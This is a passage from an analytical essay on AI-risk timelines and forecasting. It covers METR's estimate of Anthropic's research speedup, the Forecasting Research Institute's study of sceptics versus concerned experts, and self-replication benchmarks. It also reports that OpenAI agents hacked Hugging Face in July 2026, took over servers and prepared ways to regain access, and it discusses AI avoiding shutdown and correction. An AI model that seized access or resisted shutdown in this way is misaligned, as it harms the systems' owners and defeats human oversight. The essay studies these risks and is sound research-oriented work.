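METR's estimate of the speedup varies widely, from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speedup would help others go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI alone can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model.

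Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. Those using its best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. Such impressions can be badly wrong. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They believed AI had made them 20% faster, but it had made them 19% slower (Second Thoughts, *Not So Fast*). METR (2026) judged in May that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because it was small and its questions were too coarse.

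Still, a 12-fold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. If AI speeds up a share f of the work 12-fold and leaves the rest as slow as before, the overall speedup is

1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

If assistants speed up half of the work (f = 1/2), the overall pace increases by a factor of about 1.85. The other half might be waiting for experiments to finish on expensive chips. On these assumptions, even infinitely fast assistants would only double the pace, unless they also took over some of the slow half. But METR saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks that would prevent further progress.

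Until that autumn, people who expected slow progress could point out that no company had shown a sustained doubling of its research pace. In its public report that August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version of the report made this claim less confidently, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in it. METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

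Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's findings led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI builds better AI without people, less than a year away. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt, who takes the risks of AI seriously, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. But a year at double speed at one company doesn't show that the pace will last. If it did last, and if the institute's experts had assumed the old pace, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 would shrink to 12. If it ended after a year, the date would come only about a year sooner.

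### The case for a long wait

Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) brought together the main reasons for thinking dangerous AI is far off. It argued that larger training runs were giving smaller gains, and that new reasoning methods had helped mostly in fields with clear answers. In a March 2025 AAAI report, 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. The Brookings article concluded that there was "still plenty of time" to make AI safe, since there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician.

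That last claim looks much less plausible now than it did sixteen months ago. The AAAI result has held up better, but it concerned the present approach. A respondent could doubt that scaling alone would be enough and still expect someone to discover by 2030 what else was needed.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, and the computer scientist Jacob Browning wrote in 2023 that a system trained on language alone would never approximate human intelligence, even if it trained "until the heat death of the universe". They think it has to learn from the world that the words describe. According to Alliancy, LeCun still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026. Their lack of experience of the world may well explain why these models remain clumsy at some things a child can do. But the best models now also learn from images and from acting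 in simulated environments, and it is unclear how much of LeCun's objection applies to them. His objection is also about human-level intelligence, and a system can break into a server without understanding the physical world as people do. LeCun's own estimate in 2024 was "years, maybe decades", which overlaps with many of the forecasts in the table.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton expect AI to matter as much as electricity did, and to spread about as slowly. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because their owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor think that inventing a method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt those products each have their own delays, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a finding that 40% of American adults had used generative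 AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. So a company could invent a very capable system years before anyone let it run a hospital or a power grid.

Even people who expect superintelligence soon accept part of this. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, who wrote in November 2026 that models still lack "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". He was reacting to a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, by an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude. Mathematicians were still checking the proof. Wang considers the remaining gaps minor, but the same kind of practical work delayed the electrification of factories.

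Slow adoption offers the least protection inside the AI companies, which can use their models before releasing them to customers. Anthropic was using several unreleased models in its research while METR was there. The attack on Hugging Face also came mostly from an unreleased model.

### Three dates

The debate tends to run three dates together: when AI becomes capable of something dangerous, when it gets the access it needs to do it, and when work on safety has to begin. Nearly all the forecasts concern capability. A simple calculation connects it with the others:

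date of danger = the later of the capability date and the access date

latest start = date of danger − time the safety work takes

People usually use the median forecast in such a calculation, although it gives only an even chance of finishing in time. In the 2023 survey, the researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, and a 10% chance by 2027. If such machines would be dangerous and would get access immediately, and the safety work takes 20 years, the work would have to start by 2027 for an even chance of finishing first, and by 2007 for a 90% chance. If access came ten years after capability, the dates would be 2037 and 2017.

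Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mostly about the access date, which depends on what owners permit. But in July 2026, OpenAI's agents obtained much of their access without permission. If a system can break into computers, greater capability can bring its access date forward, so refusing to connect it to anything important protects people only partly.

Ng's 2015 argument was partly about how long safety work takes. He thought that nobody could usefully begin before knowing what the dangerous systems would look like. That was a fair reason to wait in 2015, but it is much weaker now that researchers can train a misaligned model and study it. His comparison with aeroplanes suggests that safety problems can be worked on as they appear, with hardly any head start. The World Economic Forum article estimated that safety work would take several decades. The forecasts in the table can't show which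 view is closer to the truth, because they cover only when AI would become capable, not how long it would take to make it safe.

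## What evidence would separate the two positions

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together two groups that agreed about when powerful AI would arrive but disagreed sharply about how dangerous it would be. It asked them to work out what evidence would change their minds.

### Eight weeks of argument

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), the institute recruited 22 people. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in an earlier tournament. The other eleven were safety researchers and others who knew AI well, whom the institute expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. It began looking for them with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

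The sceptics read about the case for concern and questioned specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Everyone debated on a private forum and, every two weeks, had a video call with someone from the other group in which each had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The institute counted extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years as an existential catastrophe, but not a permanent loss of control that left most people alive.

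| Group | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. But three of the six credited the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after the release of GPT-4, which had nothing to do with the sceptics' arguments. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the estimates moved so little, because in a survey at the end, each group listed the other's best arguments much as the other group did.

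The two groups also agreed about something that people who think dangerous AI is distant often dispute. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people at thinking tasks in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median concerned participant gave 88%. If AI of that kind counts as a "sufficiently dangerous system", dividing each group's final estimate by these figures gives the chance of catastrophe once it exists:

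sceptics: 0.12% ÷ 90% ≈ 0.13%

concerned: 20% ÷ 88% ≈ 23%

The results are rough because the medians may come from different people and the study's question also covered deliberate misuse. Still, on these numbers, almost none of the disagreement is about when powerful AI will arrive.

Many sceptics would object that AI good at mental work is not yet dangerous. They thought it would also need much better robots, and that many important tasks would still need people. The median sceptic expected that AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. The groups were much closer when the institute asked about a wider range of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, such as AI halving the world's population. The sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned put it at 40%.

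### The questions that mattered most

The participants and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas for events that might change people's minds, nearly all of which would happen or fail to happen by 2030. They turned the best into forecasting questions. For each one, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues then calculated how much each person should expect to learn from the answer:

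value = P(C) × D(P(U|C) ‖ P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U|not C) ‖ P(U))

C is the event, U is the catastrophe, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how far the answer moves a person's estimate. Dividing the question's value by the value of an oracle that reveals whether the catastrophe will happen gives a percentage. For example, suppose someone gives the catastrophe a 20% chance and the event a 35% chance. If the event would raise their estimate of the catastrophe to 28%, and its absence would lower it to 15.7%, the question has about 2% of the oracle's value.

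The concerned group's best question was whether at least three of five named safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030. It was worth 2.4% of the oracle to that group and nothing to the median sceptic. The sceptics' best question was whether the median superforecaster would, in 2030, put the risk of extinction at 5% or more. Both groups probably reasoned that if people they trusted changed their minds, something important must have happened. That is sensible, but it doesn't help anyone work out what to look for.

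The concerned group's other leading questions included whether major powers would go to war and whether most experts would accept a solution to the alignment problem. The sceptics cared more about technology that could kill everyone and about an AI swinging an election on its own initiative. Faster US economic growth made no difference to the median member of either group, although people often discuss it as a sign of AI progress.

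One question was better than the rest at bringing the groups together. It asked whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models could work out how to replicate themselves, acquire resources, and avoid being shut down outside a controlled setting. The study illustrates its effect with two participants under invented names:

| | Yael (concerned) | Blake (sceptic) | Gap |
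|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate in 2023 | 22.9% | 0.20% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 30.5% | 0.22% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% | 19.2 points |

Between them, Yael and Blake gave the finding a chance of about 22%, so they should expect a gap in 2030 of 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points. Answering the best question in the study would therefore narrow their disagreement by about one point, mainly because Yael would worry less if the evaluators found no model with all three abilities. If the evaluators did find one, Yael and Blake would be further apart than before.

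### Where the questions stand in late 2026

Three and a half years later, several of these questions look different. The table shows the group median forecasts from 2023 for an event by 2030.

| Event | Concerned | Sceptics | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | Evidence of parts of this, but not of all three together |
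| Developers disable an expensive AI of their own after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | Arguably happened in July 2026 |
| AI supplies the key to one of the most famous unsolved problems in mathematics | 10% | 20% | Mathematicians are checking a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis |
| Governments enforce an international pause of at least six months | 5% | 3% | Companies have paused some of their own work for weeks |
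| AI causes 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | The attack on Hugging Face came nowhere near this |

The question about disabling an AI counts hacking as power-seeking. After its agents hacked Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped work with the research model's family and locked away the weights. A strict judge might not accept that as disabling the model, or might want proof that it had cost the required $10 million, though it very probably had.

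If the event does count, then based on the groups' own forecasts from 2023, the median concerned participant would have gone from 25% to 30%, and the median sceptic from 0.1% to 0.2%. The two sides would have ended up about five percentage points further apart, even though the sceptics had thought the event only one-sixth as likely as the concerned group did.

These conditional forecasts deserve limited weight because most participants spent ten minutes or less on each. When the concerned group reconsidered one question for about an hour, its median estimate of the risk after two increasingly destructive AI disasters fell from 37% to 17%. Several members had also said that new policies would hardly affect their estimates, shortly before others in the group lowered theirs because of new interest in policy.

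### Can a model copy itself and survive?

Whether AI systems can replicate themselves is still worth following, because OpenAI's agents would have needed many of the same skills to keep running after their test. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 on these skills in early 2023 and found it ineffective at them.

*RepliBench* (2025), by Black, Stickland and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested self-replication in more detail. It divided self-replication into getting money and computers, stealing a model's weights, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping the copy running. The best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of 20 kinds of task, but on only 9 of 20 in their hardest versions. It had trouble passing the identity checks that some services require and setting up copies that would last, and the paper concluded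 that models did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating. By the end of 2025, the institute was reporting that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from 5% to 60% in two years, though it still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

A model that often succeeds at each stage of a task may still usually fail to complete the whole task. If a model had a 60% chance of success at each of four independent stages, it would complete all four only 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time. Its chances would be better if it could retry a failed stage, and worse if its first mistake alerted the defenders.

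In July 2026, OpenAI's agents showed some of these skills outside a replication test, taking over servers and preparing ways to regain access. But they did not set up copies of their own model elsewhere, so METR's report on the attack falls short of the finding the forecasters had in mind.

Even a clear finding could be disputed. Avoiding shutdown might mean starting a second copy when someone deletes the first, or hiding in well-guarded computer centres, which is far harder. One sceptic pointed out that a model might only just meet each condition, never leave the laboratory, and have no tendency to harm anybody. He also thought the finding would lead people to improve their safeguards. Some of the concerned participants said they would worry less, because the finding would mean that the evaluators were doing their job.

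### Why the same evidence can leave people apart

The arithmetic behind this is Bayes' theorem, which tells people how to revise a probability when they learn something new. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the concerned view is right than if it is wrong. The figures below are illustrative, except for the first and last starting points, which are the two groups' final medians.

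| Starting probability | After evidence three times likelier under the concerned view | Likelihood ratio needed to reach 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | about 43% | none |
| 1% | about 3% | about 25 |
| 0.12% | about 0.4% | about 208 |

Two people who start with risk estimates of 20% and 1% can see the same evidence, agree about what it means, and reason perfectly, yet the gap between their estimates can still grow from 19 percentage points to 40.

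More evidence would eventually bring their estimates together. Three independent observations of this strength would take the sceptic from 1% to about 21%, although by then the other person would be at 87%. This calculation assumes the observations are independent. METR, OpenAI and Hugging Face all published accounts of the same attack, so treating those accounts as three separate warnings would count one event three times.

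A sceptic can't consistently expect to be persuaded, because a person's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can give at most a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So a sceptic who says that no likely event in the next few years would change their mind much may simply be consistent.

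Disagreement about the likelihood ratio itself is a harder problem. The study's forecasts imply that a finding that models can replicate would have a ratio of about 1.5 for Yael and 1.1 for Blake. On some questions, participants disagreed about the direction. Ten of the 22 thought a year of world economic growth above 15% would be a sign of higher risk, eight thought it would be a sign of lower risk, and four thought it would be neither. Some thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI, and others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

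If people decide what an event means only after it happens, both camps can say it supports them. Writing down beforehand how much more likely the event is under one position than the other prevents that. It would also be useful to know whether a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.12% has seen strong evidence of safety or just started with a low estimate.

### What would make sceptics take the threat seriously

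Some sceptics have described what they would need to see. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine *Noema* by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues, responded to the 2023 statement on extinction from AI. Agüera y Arcas works at Google and the other three at universities in Montreal. They found three ways one species has caused the extinction of another: competing for resources, hunting, and changing the environment.

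Richards and colleagues think none of these applies to AI yet. People supply AI with its electricity, chips and buildings, so a superintelligent AI would presumably see that it needed them. That would change only if machines could run the entire supply chain without people, from mining and shipping to building power stations and chip factories. AI could kill huge numbers of people if it had autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction, but governments would have to build such systems first. It could do harm through its use of energy, but people decide how many data centres to build. Richards and colleagues call these steps checkpoints, and believe people will see the danger coming and have time to act.

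This is more useful than a general statement that the risk is remote, because anyone can check whether a mine or a chip factory still needs workers. The essay accepts that AI could accidentally cause millions of deaths, but argues that flawed and not very intelligent systems are more likely to do this than a superintelligence. It supports continued research on existential risk but opposes governments making it a global priority, partly because attention is limited.

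An AI would preserve people because it needs them only if it understood its situation and planned well, and a system that does damage by mistake may do neither. The enchanted broom in Wiener's fable would have kept carrying water whether or not it needed the boy. The essay is about extinction, so it does not address the possibility that an AI could need human labour without leaving people in control.

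Checkpoints also work only if people notice when AI reaches one. OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble for weeks before the July attack but did not understand them. The comparison is a little unfair, because a government would find it harder to overlook a fully automated mining industry than a message board on a server. But an AI that could break into computers might gain access to a dangerous system without waiting for anyone to approve it. Richards and colleagues consider that an AI might manipulate people into helping it, and they recommend better education and tools against manipulation. These would probably help against the fraud they have in mind, but might not help much against an AI much better at persuasion than any person.

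### The evidence as it stood in 2023

Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the forecasting study, had already examined the evidence in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023). She divided the argument into steps and assessed how well researchers had supported each. To do this, she read the literature, collected known cases, and interviewed six researchers.

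The best-supported step was that AI systems follow their instructions literally without doing what was intended. One collection alone listed more than 70 examples, including OpenAI's boat. Most came from games and simulations, but some had hurt people. A health-care screening system in use in 2019 used patients' predicted costs to estimate how ill they were. Because hospitals spent less on Black patients, the system rated them healthier than white patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

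Hadshar also reported early signs that the problem grows with ability. In one study of agents with badly specified goals, the more capable agents departed further from what their designers wanted, sometimes suddenly. But she found no catastrophic example. She explained that one would be unusual because the error would have to be subtle enough for people to still use the system in a high-stakes setting, and then lead to extremely different behaviour there.

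The evidence for two other steps was weaker. One was goal misgeneralisation, in which a model learns a goal that matches the intended one throughout training but diverges from it afterwards. Examples were few, open to more than one interpretation, and harmless in themselves. The other was AI seeking power to achieve the wrong goal. There were good theoretical arguments and some formal proofs for this, but no public example. She concluded that nobody could be very confident either that the existential risk was large or that there was none.

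The review is out of date on power-seeking. OpenAI's agents have since taken control of computers because they thought it would help them pass a test, which is roughly what the theory predicts. Their goal was trivial and their power didn't last, so this is an example of power-seeking, but not of power-seeking causing a catastrophe.

A sceptic could accept most of her conclusion without becoming alarmed. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% may also be unable to rule it out, and there are plenty of disasters that nobody can rule out. All six researchers she interviewed worked on existential risk from AI. She chose them because they knew the evidence, but people who had looked at the same evidence and gone to work on something else might have judged it differently. Several told her that examples from present systems were only a small part of why they were worried. That may be reasonable, since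 the systems they fear do not exist yet, but it makes their view harder to test.

### A danger that simple models might miss

Vojtěch Kovařík, Christian van Merwijk and Ida Mattsson took up this difficulty in *Extinction Risks from AI: Invisible to Science?* (2024). They asked what a formal model would have to contain before anyone could use it to test the hypothesis that almost any goal, if an AI pursued it to the extreme, would lead to human extinction. They took no position on whether the hypothesis is true.

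They answer that a model has to include the features the argument depends on. For example, a model with no people and no switch can't support or refute the argument that an AI would stop people from switching it off. Each added feature makes the model more complicated, and a model with all of them might be too complicated to analyse. Researchers could then study simple models for years, find nothing alarming, and learn very little about the real danger.

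Both reassuring and frightening results can be limited by the conditions behind them. OpenAI's boat couldn't leave its game, so its harmless circling doesn't show what a similar agent would do in a harbour. Marklund and colleagues' theorem about catastrophe assumes that the designer never corrects the objective, so it can't show whether correction would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

A danger doesn't become more likely because scientists can't detect it. If a simple model would look reassuring whether or not the danger was real, that result has a likelihood ratio of 1, and someone who gave the danger a 1% chance beforehand should still give it 1%. People who make the argument from error also can't fairly count every alarming experiment as support and dismiss every reassuring one as too simple to matter.

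Researchers can also test such arguments without formal models, by giving a real agent an off switch and watching what it does. They can't run an experiment on extinction, but most of the steps that would lead to it, such as escaping a test or avoiding correction, happen on a smaller scale first if they happen at all.

### Five tests that don't require a catastrophe

The argument from distance is mainly about dates, so on its own it implies little about how AI will fail. But most of its defenders also expect people to have time to correct mistakes as they appear, as Ng's comparison with aeroplanes suggests. With that expectation included, its predictions differ from those of the argument from error on five points.

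The most direct test is whether the same mistake does more harm with a more capable model. Researchers could repeat a fixed set of mistakes, such as leaving an internet connection open, in simulations with successive generations of models. They would have to record both how often each model misbehaved and how much damage it did. Suppose an old model misbehaved in 80% of runs and did one unit of damage each time, while a new one misbehaved in 30% but did ten units. The average harm per run would rise from 0.8 to 3 units. A steady rise over several generations would count against the argument from distance, while flat or falling harm would count against the argument from error.

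It is harder to measure how many errors developers catch before deployment, because nobody can count the ones they missed. Software testers sometimes get round this by planting errors on purpose:

estimated real errors = real errors found × errors planted ÷ planted errors found

If reviewers find 40 of 50 planted errors, along with 20 real ones, there are probably about 25 real errors, five of them still undetected. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so the true number could be higher. "Deployment" should also include use inside the company, since the model behind most of the July attack was never meant for release. If reviewers still catch close to 100% of serious errors as models improve, the argument from error becomes much weaker. If that share falls, or if outsiders usually find the errors, the argument from distance becomes much weaker.

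To find out whether a fix lasts, a company would have to leave it unchanged and test it on later models. If the same method kept working on several stronger generations, including against faults it wasn't designed for, that would weaken the argument from error. If each new generation needed a new fix, and each fix took longer to find, that would weaken the claim that there is plenty of time.

Whether failures are systematic or random also matters, though this is the least decisive of the five. A systematic error may do more damage, but inspectors also have more chances to find it. A failure that many copies of a model share and that ordinary testing does not reveal would count most against the argument from distance. Failures that became rarer and more scattered as models improved would count against the argument from error.

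Finally, people need to be able to recover from a failure, and the relevant quantity is a ratio:

safety margin = time needed to do irreversible harm ÷ time needed to notice and stop it

In July 2026 OpenAI took more than a week to trace the attack to its own agents, which was soon enough because the agents were nowhere near doing irreversible harm. Companies could use unannounced drills to measure how long they take to trace an attack, but the time agents would need to do irreversible harm would always be partly a guess. If that time remained many times longer than the tracing time as models became more capable, or the ratio between them grew, this would count against the argument from error. If the ratio shrank towards 1, this would count heavily against the argument from distance, even if nothing terrible had happened yet.

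| Test | The argument from error predicts | The argument from distance predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Does harm per error grow with capability? | Yes, the same mistake does more damage with a stronger model | No, or so slowly that safeguards keep up |
| Do developers catch errors before deployment? | They miss some serious ones, including in internal use | They catch nearly all the serious ones |
| Do fixes hold in stronger models? | Many stop working or only hide the fault | Most carry over, and the rest are quick to replace |
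| Are failures systematic? | Often, with many copies failing in the same way | Rarely, and the systematic ones are easy to find |
| Does recovery stay possible? | The safety margin shrinks as models improve | The margin stays large for decades |
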